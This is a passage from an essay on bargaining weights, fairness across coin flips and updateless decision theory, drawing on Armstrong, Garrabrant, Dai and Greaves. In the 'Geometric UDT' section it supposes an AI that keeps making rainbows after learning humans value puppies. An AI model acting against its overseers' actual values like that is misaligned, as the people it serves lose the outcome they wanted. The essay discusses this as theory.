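Without a compromise, both players act selfishly and get 0. The two columns of utilities already have the same variance, so normalising doesn't change their relative scale. The sum of utilities is largest when player 1 helps and player 2 still acts selfishly. Player 1 then gets −1 and has no reason to take part. Treutlein adds that updateless agents and agents who know very little in advance would also object, because they too have prior beliefs, and the trade has to be worth making according to those beliefs. He recommends choosing a point on the frontier first and deriving the weights from it.

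Normalisation also makes the weight depend on options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine an administrator who is torn between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has to choose among grant proposals:

| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
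| Pointless experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he gives both theories the same range. Among the first three proposals, each theory's values span 10 points, so he adds them unchanged, and disease eradication wins with 24. When the fourth proposal arrives, the first theory's range grows to 70, and he must divide its values by seven. Cash transfers now win, by 11.4 to 11.1, because of the addition of a proposal that is very bad on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that he can avoid this by measuring the range only among Pareto-optimal options. They also note that a badly chosen disagreement point would make Nash's rule vulnerable to the same problem.

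### How much control over the other party is worth

Armstrong later tried to set the scale by what each party has to offer. In *Gains from trade*, a galactic republic meets a slug that owns at most one leaf. If they normalised their utilities without considering what each could offer, a good part of the galaxy's output would go to the slug. Armstrong's alternative, the Mutual Worth solution, sets each party's utility at 0 for the default outcome and at 1 for the outcome it would get with complete control over the other's decisions, then maximises the sum. Because the republic could gain only a leaf while the slug could gain a galaxy, the rule scales the republic's utilities up and the slug's down by enormous factors, and the republic gets nearly everything.

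Unlike Nash's rule, this rule can leave a party worse off than the default. If waiting is the default in the 95% example, Ann would gain 4.775 from complete control and Ben would gain 0.725. μ is then about 6.6 again, and Ben gets 0.5.

Armstrong accepted such losses because of what the parties can expect in advance. Suppose a party is equally likely to face a given situation and its mirror image. On the normalised scales, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it h either way. The Mutual Worth rule gives it x in one case and y in the other, and x + y is at least 2h because (h, h) was available. With a deal of (1/2, −1/4), the party gains 1/2 in one case and loses 1/4 in the other.

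The commenter Wei Dai tested the rule on simple cases. In one, two people each own one unit of a resource. The first person values every unit equally. The second values the first unit at the same rate, the next 0.9 units at a ninth of that rate, and anything beyond that at nothing. The second person could gain at most 0.1 from trade and the first person could gain 1, so the rule multiplies the second person's utilities by ten. The first person then gives nine tenths of their property to the second, who ends up with 1.9 units.

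In another of Dai's cases, both people value the resource linearly and one owns slightly more. The richer person has less to gain from controlling the other, so the rule gives their utility slightly more weight, and they take everything. If the other person had owned slightly more instead, that person would have taken everything. Another commenter noticed that the richer person would therefore turn down a gift to both of them if it left the other slightly ahead.

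Armstrong agreed with the calculations but replied that any rule that maximises a sum will go to one end of a straight frontier, and that this is no worse in expectation than the middle, since utilities already include people's dislike of risk. Dai gave the example of someone who is equally likely to meet a slightly richer person or a person with almost nothing. Under this rule, that someone has an even chance of losing everything and otherwise gains very little. Armstrong then said that he had assumed complete ignorance about whom one might meet, and that parties who know more will look for whichever rule suits them.

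I think that concession is decisive for Ann and Ben. They know the odds, so Ben cannot expect to be on the winning side as often as Ann.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a thought experiment that removes that knowledge. Imagine someone behind a veil of ignorance who will turn out to be Ann or Ben, with equal probability, and who wants the highest expected utility. This person would maximise the average of the two utilities, which means a μ of 1 if both scales have the same unit. In the 95% example, they would expect 5 from that weight and 2.75 from waiting. These figures are the same as for the fair coin because not knowing who you are also makes the two positions symmetric.

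There are two difficulties with using this to set μ. First, the person behind the veil would weigh Ann and Ben equally only after putting their gains in a common unit, and we can't tell from the numbers in the example how a unit for Ann compares with a unit for Ben. If a unit for Ben is worth three of Ann's, the veil gives a μ of 3. Second, Ben is not actually behind the veil. He may accept the argument on moral grounds, but it gives him no self-interested reason to take 0.5.

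Scott Garrabrant took a different approach to the missing unit in a series of LessWrong posts on what he calls geometric rationality. Someone behind the veil could maximise the average utility, as Harsanyi would, or the utility of whoever does worst. Both methods depend on how each person's utilities are scaled. A person whose utilities are huge can dominate the average, and a person who is almost impossible to please can dominate the minimum. Garrabrant showed that if we know the zero points, there is always a scaling on which both methods recommend the same choice, and this choice is the Nash solution.

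We can check this with (7.25, 0.725), the Nash solution when both people get 0 without a deal. If we divide Ann's utilities by 7.25 and Ben's by 0.725, each of them gets 1. On the new scales, the two utilities add up to at most 2 in any deal, so this deal has the highest average. It also has the highest minimum, because neither person can get more than 1 without the other getting less than 1. The method produces the unit, and with it a μ of 10, but it still needs a zero point for each person, and we have seen that the result depends heavily on those zero points.

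The name comes from the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their utilities. A geometrically rational group first calculates each member's expected utility over all possible outcomes, then maximises the geometric mean of these expected utilities. Members can have unequal shares, which appear as exponents in the product.

### The couple who might move to California

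Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob prefers Boston strongly enough that they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But they think there is an 80% chance that Bob will be offered a job in California, which he would like far better than either city. California is about as good for Alice as Boston, and they will certainly go if the offer comes. They decide that if it doesn't come, they will move to Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in the 80% of cases where they go to California.

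Garrabrant gives no numbers, but these fit his description:

| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 |

Between Atlanta and Boston alone, the products are 3 and 8, so the couple choose Boston. When California is also possible, they compare two policies. "California, otherwise Boston" gives Alice an expected 2 and Bob 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, for a product of 17.6. "California, otherwise Atlanta" gives Alice 2.2 and Bob 8.2, for a product of 18.04, so Atlanta becomes their second choice.

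The prospect of California gives Alice's utility more weight. The couple in effect maximise Bob's utility plus μ times Alice's, and Atlanta beats Boston when μ is above 3. Nash's rule implies a μ of 4/2 = 2 when the two cities are the only options and a μ of 8.2/2.2, or about 3.7, when California is also possible. If the offer falls through and they keep the weight, they go to Atlanta because California was once possible. If they instead bargain again as though it had never been possible, they go to Boston.

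This breaks the independence axiom, one of the axioms from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility. Under the axiom, if you prefer Boston to Atlanta, you must also prefer an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Boston to an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Atlanta. But the couple's preference between Boston and Atlanta reverses when the 80% chance of California is added.

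The standard argument for the axiom is that anyone who breaks it can become a "money pump", someone who pays repeatedly to undo their own choices. A bookmaker lets the couple choose a policy, and they choose Atlanta as the fallback. Then the offer falls through, and the bookmaker lets them switch to Boston for a penny. If they now preferred Boston, they would pay for something they could have had for nothing.

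But they don't want to switch. They would prefer Boston if California had never been possible. Here, Bob had an 80% chance of California and accepted Atlanta as part of the same agreement. The pump works only on a couple who choose the policy together and then bargain again when they get the news. Garrabrant calls his couple updateless because they still take the lost chance of California into account. He also suggests that if they had never discussed the fallback, they should work out what they would have agreed to and do that. This is more controversial, and moves towards updateless decision theory.

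Once μ is fixed at 3.7, the couple's choices satisfy independence, because a weighted sum with a constant weight is an ordinary utility function. That function ranks Atlanta above Boston with or without California. But the rule used to set μ at 3.7 violates independence, because the weight it gives depends on everything that might happen.

### A procedure or a preference?

Several readers doubted that Garrabrant had found a fault in the axiom. One argued that groups have procedures for reaching decisions rather than preferences in the relevant sense, and that a procedure can be worth having for practical reasons without behaving like a preference. This reader appealed to a theorem by Harsanyi. As Treutlein states it, if a compromise utility function never ranks one option below another when every member likes the first at least as much, it must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.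 On this view, "geometric rationality" is a misleading name for Nash bargaining.

Peitler gives the simplest form of the argument. An arbitrator has one indivisible item and two claimants, and under Nash's rule should toss a coin. If the arbitrator has a utility function u, the toss is worth the average of u(first claimant gets it) and u(second claimant gets it), and an average cannot be higher than both of its terms. So an arbitrator who strictly prefers the toss to either direct award is not maximising expected utility. Peitler thinks we like the toss for other reasons. People like to see that they have been treated alike, a toss is the natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. To set these reasons aside, we should imagine that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret.

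Another reader kept the axiom by describing the outcomes more finely. If "Atlanta after losing the offer" and "Atlanta when there was never an offer" are different outcomes, the couple can rank them differently and still satisfy independence. That works formally, but it makes the axiom much weaker, since almost any pattern of choice satisfies it under some description. Yet another reader suggested that Bob should compensate Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant agreed that with efficient compensation at a fixed rate they should maximise the sum, but he had made the decision large so that compensation would not be available.

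Garrabrant answered the main objection by asking why we should say that Bob can have preferences if a couple cannot, since Bob also has several conflicting aims. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take a middle position. They accept that the axiom does not strictly apply to Nash's rule, because the axiom concerns preferences and the rule specifies only what to choose from a given set of options. They translate the axiom into a condition on choices and show that Nash's rule breaks that too, but they do not count this in itself as an objection.

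The objection is strong against the view that a group should keep using Nash's rule as its standing preference. It is much weaker against Ann and Ben, who need a procedure only once, to choose a weight. That weight then gives them a preference that satisfies every axiom. If the weight produces a tie, as it does at (6.01, 0.85), even Peitler's arbitrator can hold a lottery.

### Who is the party to the bargain?

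We have assumed that Ben, before the flip, bargains on behalf of Ben after heads and Ben after tails. Garrabrant gives an example in which this assumption looks wrong.

One person has two aims. Two thirds of him wants to save the world, and one third wants to play video games. He may find himself in any of five kinds of world, all equally likely, and an hour of work does twice as much good in world 2 as in world 1, three times as much in world 3, and so on. If p₁ to p₅ are the fractions of time he works in each world, the side that wants to save the world cares about

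p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

If the side that likes games is a single party that cares about total playing time (5 minus the sum of the p's), the weighted Nash solution is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and work all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5. This is the same kind of trade as the one between Ann and Ben.

Garrabrant thinks this exploits the player in world 5, who wants to play games in their own world and doesn't benefit when a counterpart in world 1 plays all day. So he divides the player into five parties, one for each world, who share the original weight of one third equally. The solution is then to work none of the time in world 1, half in world 2, two thirds in world 3, three quarters in world 4 and four fifths in world 5. The side that wants to save the world stays undivided because it cares equally about all five.

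Here is how the two agreements compare with working two thirds of the time everywhere:

| Agreement | Good done, on the scale above | Average time spent playing | Playing time in world 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds work everywhere | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| One player | 12 | 40% | 0% |
| Five players | 10 | 46% | 20% |

If we divide Ann and Ben in the same way, we get four parties, each caring only about what happens on one side of the coin. The Nash product then splits into a part for heads and a part for tails, and each part is largest with an even lottery, which is what Ann and Ben get by waiting. So if the informed versions are the real parties, we should expect bargaining after the flip. By their standards it wastes nothing, because the Ben who sees heads gains nothing from a prize that goes to the Ben who sees tails.

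Whether we should divide people like this depends on what they care about. By the definition of utility in the coin example, Ben before the flip is willing to give up a little after heads for the chance of a lot after tails. Garrabrant says that the part of himself that wants to play would not make this kind of trade between worlds. Before it knew which world it was in, it would choose less total play spread evenly over more play concentrated in a few worlds. A simpler explanation may be that the first hour of play is worth more than the eighth, in which case a single player would also want to spread the hours. The case for five parties also requires that a person in one world be indifferent to how things go for counterparts in the others, which is more plausible for games than for saving the world.

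### One decision at a time, or all together

Under Nash's rule, the parties must also decide how much to include in the grand game. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving $1 million to homeless people and giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. On the utilitarian theory, it is much better to give the money to reduce extinction risk and slightly better to kill one than to let two die. On the common-sense theory, it is much better not to kill and slightly better to help the homeless.

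| | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, then under Nash's rule Jenny tosses a coin for each choice, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories. If they bargain over the two choices together, she lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which has a value of 9 on both theories.

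Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that Nash's rule gives different answers depending on how choices are grouped. In principle Jenny should bargain over every choice she will ever face, but nobody can do that. In practice she has to consider a few choices at a time, and there is no privileged way to group them. A theory that maximises a weighted sum on fixed scales doesn't have this problem if the choices are morally independent of each other. This is one of their main reasons for tentatively preferring such a theory.

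A fixed weight, chosen by bargaining over all the choices together, would combine the two approaches. In Jenny's case a rough weight is enough, since any μ between 1/19 and 19 favours the compromise. With μ at 1, she can take the choices one at a time. On the donation, 19 points for the utilitarian theory outweigh 1 point for the common-sense theory, and on the killing the common-sense theory wins by the same margin. But she can find a suitable weight only by looking at both choices together. Bargaining over the donation alone, with its stakes of 19 and 1, would have put μ at 19, one end of the range, and bargaining over the killing alone would have put it at 1/19, the other end.

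## What does updateless decision theory say about keeping the weight?

Suppose Ann and Ben agree on a μ of 1 and the fair coin lands heads. Ben gets nothing under the agreement, but he could get 0.5 if they bargained again. Updateless decision theory (UDT) can give him a reason to keep the agreement. The theory grew out of a puzzle in which one person has already lost a coin flip.

### Paying after a lost flip

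Vladimir Nesov posed the puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a LessWrong post from March 2009. Omega, an imaginary being who predicts people reliably and never lies, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again, and paying has no other effect.

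Before the toss, someone who would pay can expect

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

and someone who would refuse can expect 0. A person who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing. Nesov rules this out, because you hear of the game only after the toss.

An agent who updates gives heads a probability of zero after learning that the coin landed tails. Paying then costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so the agent refuses. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, both recommend refusing. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what you could expect on learning that you had done them. Followers of either theory would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss, so they are dynamically inconsistent. Wolfgang Schwarz's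 *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* calls a plan "rationally choosable" if you could rationally settle on it in advance, and "rationally implementable" if you could rationally take each step when it comes. For these agents, the plan to pay is choosable but not implementable.

Here, what you would do after tails determines what you get after heads. In the example of Alice and her raingear, what she would do on a wet day did not affect how she fared on a dry one, so this problem did not arise.

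### Choosing by the prior

Wei Dai, whose objections to the Mutual Worth rule came up earlier, published the theory in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The name came later, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* records. In its simplest form, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

where P(w) is the prior probability of world w and U(w, π) is the agent's utility in that world if it follows π. The agent then does whatever π prescribes for the observation it has made. It uses the observation to look up an action and leaves the probabilities alone.

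In the mugging, a policy of paying lowers utility by 100 in the tails world and raises it by 10,000 in the heads world, for an expected gain of 4,950. After seeing tails, an updating agent drops the heads world before comparing the two policies, so it counts only the loss.

Dropping a world is often harmless. Dai points out that an agent can ignore any world that its choice does not affect, without setting that world's probability to zero and rescaling the others. In one of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn with five red and five white balls, and before each draw states a probability that the next ball is red. Under the example's scoring rule, the best policy is always to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is one half at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent who updated by Bayes' rule would give the same answers.

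In Dai's original version, the agent chose an action only for the observation it had actually made. In a revision from February 2010, it chooses a whole policy, which gives an action for every possible observation. This matters when actions in separate situations must fit together. Suppose two copies of a program are in separate rooms, numbered one and two, and win only if they press different buttons. If the copy in room one considers only its own action, it cannot determine which button is better, because that depends on which button is pressed in room two. Choosing a policy for both rooms solves the problem by assigning each room a different button.

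McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised version as follows. For each policy f, the agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E is a complete history of everything the agent cares about, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent follows f. It finds the best f before looking at any observation. Dai called M a "mathematical intuition" and left open how it works. For the mugging we can fill it in, since the story tells us that Omega predicts reliably. For Ann and Ben, M has to include a forecast of what the other person will do, and UDT does not supply one.

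### Ben's side of the bargain

The table compares the mugging with Ben's choice to keep a μ of 1 instead of bargaining after the flip.

| | Mugging | Ben's bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Losing side of the coin | Tails | Heads |
| What the policy costs there | $100 | 0.5 |
| What it brings on the other side | $10,000 | 5 |
| Expected gain before the flip | $4,950 | 2.25 |

If Ben updates after seeing heads, he considers only that he could have 0.5, and he asks for a new weight. If he follows updateless decision theory, he still gives tails a probability of one half when he decides. He then lets Ann have her prize if he regards this concession as part of a policy that brings him 5 more after tails.

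Armstrong told Perplexed that he insisted on dynamic consistency to connect his result with UDT agents, who are dynamically consistent. But the proof that efficient policies have a common weight does not depend on UDT. It concerns how good the policies are before the flip, so it applies to parties with any decision theory. UDT adds a motive for carrying the policy out. If Ben is a UDT agent and judged the policy best by his prior, he will follow it after heads without anyone making him.

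However, it doesn't follow that two UDT agents will keep a constant weight. UDT makes each agent consistent by its own utility function, whereas μ describes what the two do together. Suppose Ann and Ben each expect the other to demand an even lottery after a bad flip, no matter what they do themselves. Then waiting for the coin before bargaining can be the best policy for both, and both will carry it out exactly. Each is dynamically consistent, but the weight is still 10 after heads and 0.1 after tails, and each loses 2.25 compared with the agreement. Armstrong's remark also doesn't show that people ought to follow UDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which discusses a close relative of UDT, Schwarz denies that doing better in such puzzles makes a choice rational.

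### What links heads to tails

Omega rewards you after heads because of what you would have done after tails. Ben has no predictor like Omega to reward him. If the coin lands tails and Ann has to concede, she never sees whether Ben would have conceded after heads, so she can't reward him for that unless she has some other way of knowing that he would have.

Suppose each person privately chooses a policy before the coin flip. The policy is either to give way or to insist on an even lottery when the other person has the large prize.

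| Ann's policy | Ben's policy | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give way | Give way | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Insist | Give way | 5.25 | 2.50 |
| Give way | Insist | 2.50 | 5.25 |
| Insist | Insist | 2.75 | 2.75 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If Ann's choice is independent of Ben's, he gains 0.25 by insisting, whether or not she insists. UDT then implies that he should insist, as causal decision theory does. As with Alice's raingear, his action after heads affects only the heads term of his sum, so he gains nothing by making a sacrifice there.

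The link doesn't have to be perfect, though. Let p be the chance that Ann gives way if Ben's policy is to give way, and q the chance that she gives way if his policy is to insist. By giving way, Ben loses 0.5 after heads and gains 5(p − q) on average after tails. With a fair coin, this policy is worthwhile when p − q is more than 0.1. In the mugging, the threshold is only 0.01, so even a poor predictor would be enough. If Ann is generous enough to give way whatever Ben's policy is, p and q are both 1, and Ben has no reason under UDT to return the favour unless he cares about doing so.

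Readers of Nesov's post discussed the same question with a more ordinary example. A company is selling the last two tickets in a $10,000 draw for $100 each, and one of them must win. You are out, so a friend buys one for you, and it loses. Do you owe your friend $100? One reader thought so, and another thought the case was exactly like the mugging. A third asked whether your friend would have handed over the winnings only if you were someone who would have paid for a losing ticket. If not, you may still want to pay for the sake of the friendship, but that is a different reason from the one in the mugging.

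How good a policy is also depends on whom you might meet. Another commenter imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. If you might meet either Omega or No-mega, paying is the better policy only when the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. Ben similarly has to consider how likely Ann is to concede only to people who would concede to her. He also has to decide which probabilities to use.

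### Contracts, predictions and similar reasoning

A binding contract is the simplest way to get Ann and Ben to keep the weight. If they sign before the flip and someone will impose a large enough penalty for breaking the agreement, both will keep it. Even if Ben updates on the flip, he would sign because he expects 5 instead of 2.75, and after heads he would keep the agreement to avoid the penalty, so it makes no difference whether he follows UDT.

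Without a contract, they might be able to predict each other, which is easiest to arrange between computer programs that can read each other's code. A program can give way if the other program is identical to it and insist otherwise. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* attributes this rule to McAfee and mentions more flexible versions, in which a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. These arrangements don't require UDT either. One program's code causes the other's response, so an agent who follows causal decision theory can use them too.

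UDT matters more when the parties can't inspect each other but reason alike. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considers two programs that always return the same output for the same input. An agent that chooses one program's output also settles the other's. If Ann and Ben were copies in mirror-image positions, neither could choose to give way without the other giving way too, and p − q would be 1.

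Most pairs of bargainers are much less alike than this. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* stresses that two agents can share a decision theory but not a decision procedure. They may model the situation differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts when the ideal calculation is too hard. So even if Ben knows that Ann accepts UDT, he can't conclude that p − q is more than 0.1.

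A comment under Dai's post describes agents who would pay Omega but still fail to cooperate. Omega asks two people to design one AI each. The AIs will face the mugging and other one-player tests, then play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other with their code hidden. Each designer receives their own AI's total score. If the designers would defect against each other, they should want AIs that pay in the mugging and defect in the dilemma. To produce both results, the commenter suggests that the AI respond to each input with the answer its designer would have written down in advance, given enough time to prepare one for every input.

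Armstrong addressed the missing link in a later report, *Anthropic decision theory*, which describes "self-confirming linkings". These are beliefs about how one's own decision relates to other agents' decisions, and they are true if the agents hold them. If Ann and Ben both believe that each will give way exactly when the other does, and openly promise to act on this belief, they can both give way and their belief will be true. They will both insist if they expect no such connection, and that expectation will also be correct.

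### A dispute over staples

*A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, also by Dai, turns the mugging into a problem for two parties. You want as many paperclips as possible, and you control a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Someone who wants staples asks you to hand it over. If a certain digit of pi had been even instead of odd, they would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before either of you knew the digit, you would both have agreed to swap. We can treat the digit as a coin flip here, leaving aside whether mathematical facts should count as matters of chance.

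One commenter would hand over control only if sure that the other party would have done the same in their place. Another argued at first that you should keep everything, because once you know you are in control, the staple-lover has nothing to offer. Dai asked in reply what you would do if you could replace yourself with a different agent before you knew the digit. You would choose one that would later give up control, since this gives you a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of 10¹⁰. The second commenter changed position more than once and ended up unsure.

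Dai's reply is a good argument for wanting to be an agent who gives way, as long as the other party does too. It depends on the assumption that the two of you would make the deal in advance, which must be true of Ann and Ben for the sacrifice to be worthwhile.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

An example that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes keeping a commitment from being predicted to keep it. A traveller is stranded in the desert without cash. A driver offers a lift into town for $100, payable on arrival. The driver is good at reading faces and will leave unless convinced that the traveller will pay. Once in town, the traveller is safe, and paying brings no further benefit. A traveller who decides by updating would refuse at that point, so the driver leaves them in the desert. A traveller who follows UDT would pay, so they get the lift.

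The traveller gets the lift because the driver predicts payment. If the driver can't read faces and trusts nobody, honest and dishonest travellers alike stay in the desert. If the driver gives everyone a lift, a traveller who pays ends up $100 poorer than one who doesn't, so UDT recommends not paying if the traveller cares only about money and safety. UDT recommends keeping a promise when the policy of keeping it improves the agent's prospects, as judged by the prior, and attaches no value to keeping a promise as such.

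Likewise, Ben does best by keeping his promise only if what Ann does depends closely enough on whether he would keep it. If she expects him to break it after heads, and therefore plans to break hers after tails, keeping it lowers his expected utility from 2.75 to 2.5. If she trusts him and will keep her promise regardless, breaking his would give him an expected utility of 5.25.

The hitchhiker has already had the lift by the time they have to pay, but after heads Ben has received nothing and never will. He is therefore more like the person whom Omega asks for $100.

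The two cases also differ from the mugging in when the parties can commit. Even a follower of causal decision theory can get the lift by making a binding commitment before the driver looks at them. A commenter on *Can you control the past* notes that such agents, if they adopt a new way of deciding, will apply it only where the prediction comes after the change. Nesov's player hears about the game too late to commit. Ann and Ben can talk before the flip, and if they can bind themselves then, they don't have to be updateless. UDT matters more for parties who can predict each other but never made an agreement, as when Garrabrant's couple never discussed where to live if the California job fell through.

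*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes such choices as cooperating with your past self, and presents this as a less counterintuitive way to reach the same recommendations. On this view, Ben gives way after heads because his past self wanted him to. But his past self wanted this only as part of an exchange, so the reframing still relies on Ann keeping her side of it.

### Two updateless agents can still disagree

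UDT does not select μ, even when both parties can predict each other perfectly, because the utility in its formula belongs to one agent. By Ben's prior, the best outcome is for him to win on both sides of the coin, and Ann would prefer to win on both sides herself, so they still need a way to agree on a compromise.

We can see the difficulty in the example where heads has a probability of 95%. Suppose Ann insists on a deal that gives her 7 and Ben 0.75, while Ben insists on one that gives her 5.5 and him 0.9. Both deals are Pareto-optimal, and both are better for each of them than waiting, which gives Ann 4.775 and Ben 0.725. (Here they disagree only about the tie-breaker, but on curved frontiers they would disagree about μ itself.)

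If neither backs down, they end up waiting. Ann does better by holding out than by accepting Ben's terms if she thinks there is more than about a one-in-three chance that he will back down. For Ben, the threshold is one in seven. If each thinks the other has an even chance of backing down, both hold out and end up worse off. This is the game of Chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve and the worst result is that neither does.

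Being updateless doesn't solve this problem for the agents. As *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* explains, each agent may avoid letting the other's demand influence its own, because an agent known to adjust to demands invites larger ones. Two such agents in effect make their demands simultaneously, and their priors may lead them to make incompatible demands. This also creates a danger that they will race to commit first. Once they have made incompatible demands, UDT gives neither agent a reason to drop its own merely because it has learned of the other's.

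*Geometric UDT* adds a bargaining rule to the theory for a related reason. Imagine a powerful AI whose designers want it to promote human values. At first it considers rainbows and puppies equally likely to be what humans value, but it will soon find out which is right. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose that, whichever they value, humans care as much about what the AI would have done in the other case as about what it actually does.

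If the AI always makes rainbows, the result is worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an average of 100. If it makes whichever they turn out to value, the result is worth 100 or 90, for an average of 95. A UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

*Geometric UDT* instead treats the two hypotheses about human values as parties to a bargain. It applies Nash's rule, and the disagreement point is what an updating agent would do. With these numbers, the AI can't improve on that point under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so it makes whatever humans turn out to value.

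This policy also maximises a weighted sum, but with the rainbow hypothesis as the first party, μ has to be about 1.11 instead of 1. This is equivalent to raising the puppy hypothesis's prior probability from 50% to about 53%. *Geometric UDT* calls the adjusted probabilities a "fair" prior and the AI's original probabilities an "honest" prior. To find the fair prior, the AI needs Nash's rule and a disagreement point as well as UDT.

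## Is it rational to keep the agreement after losing the flip?

Suppose the coin has landed heads and nobody will enforce the agreement. Ben can let Ann have her prize, or he can ask for a new bargain and get 0.5. Perplexed, commenting on Armstrong's post, doubted that Ben had a good reason not to ask. Perplexed argued that people made up fairness so that agents with different purposes could cooperate, and asked why the parties shouldn't strike a new bargain if news makes one appropriate. Otherwise, one party may have no reason to cooperate except a promise it made when it knew less.

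From Ben's point of view after the flip, the case for a new bargain is strong. The prize after tails attracted him to the agreement, and he now knows he will never get it. Conceding would leave him 0.5 worse off and bring him nothing in return. Learning the result of the flip hasn't changed what he wants.

In favor of keeping the agreement, Ann and Ben agreed on what to do after each result, including heads, so Ben accepted the part he now dislikes. He didn't know how the coin would land, but that doesn't undermine the deal, because they could make it only while neither knew who would be lucky. And if fairness is a tool for cooperation, it works less well when people revise its terms after the flip, because each of them then gets an expected 2.75 instead of 5. But this comparison averages over both results, and Ben has to decide what to do after heads. Philosophers disagree about whether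 the comparison settles his decision.

### Three ways to treat a plan

The economist Robert Strotz raised a similar problem in 1956, about a consumer who makes a spending plan and later prefers not to follow it. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reviews three responses that later writers distinguished. Myopic choosers pick the plan that looks best now, and later do whatever looks best then. Sophisticated choosers predict what they will do later and pick the best plan that they will carry out. Resolute choosers pick the plan that is best at the start and carry it out, even if they would otherwise come to prefer something else.

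Lotito illustrates myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. Someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and stop before it does harm. Never taking it is second best, and addiction is worst. But once they have started, they will prefer to continue. A myopic chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser never starts. A resolute chooser starts and then stops in time.

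Suppose that drawing up an agreement leaves Ann and Ben each 0.1 worse off, and that Ann chooses the same way Ben does.

| Both are | What they do | Ben gets after heads | Ben gets after tails | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Make the agreement, then bargain again | 0.4 | 4.9 | 2.65 |
| Sophisticated | Wait for the coin | 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.75 |
| Resolute | Make the agreement and keep it | −0.1 | 9.9 | 4.90 |

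The resolute Ben expects the most before the flip but has the least after heads. If he is resolute but Ann is myopic, he concedes after heads and she doesn't concede after tails. He then expects only 2.4, so it would be unwise of him to be resolute with everybody.

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a more selective disposition, which he called constrained maximisation. Constrained maximisers keep agreements with people they expect to do the same. Straightforward maximisers do whatever serves them best at each point, given what others do. Which kind does better depends on how well people can tell the two kinds apart.

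We can work this out for the coin example, leaving aside the cost of drawing up agreements. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability s and both keep the agreement. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, the constrained maximiser is fooled with probability e and keeps an agreement that the other would break. In all other cases both insist on even lotteries and expect 2.75. Compared with that, a constrained maximiser gains

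2.25rs − 0.25(1 − r)e

and a straightforward maximiser gains 2.5re. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better when s is more than about 1.2 times e. If they are a tenth of the population, s has to be more than 2.1 times e, and if they are one in a hundred, about 12 times. So the disposition can pay even when people judge each other badly, unless it is very rare.

### McClennen's defence of resolute choice

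The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). In one of his examples, which Lotito works through, a person prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. These preferences violate the independence axiom, because each option in the second pair is a 34% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing.

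Suppose this person can enter a game with a 66% chance of getting nothing and a 34% chance of reaching a choice between the certain $2,400 and the gamble on $2,500. At the start, they want to enter and then gamble, which gives them a 33% chance of $2,500 overall. But if they reach the choice, they will want the certain $2,400. They can instead stay out and take a 34% chance of $2,401, with $1 otherwise.

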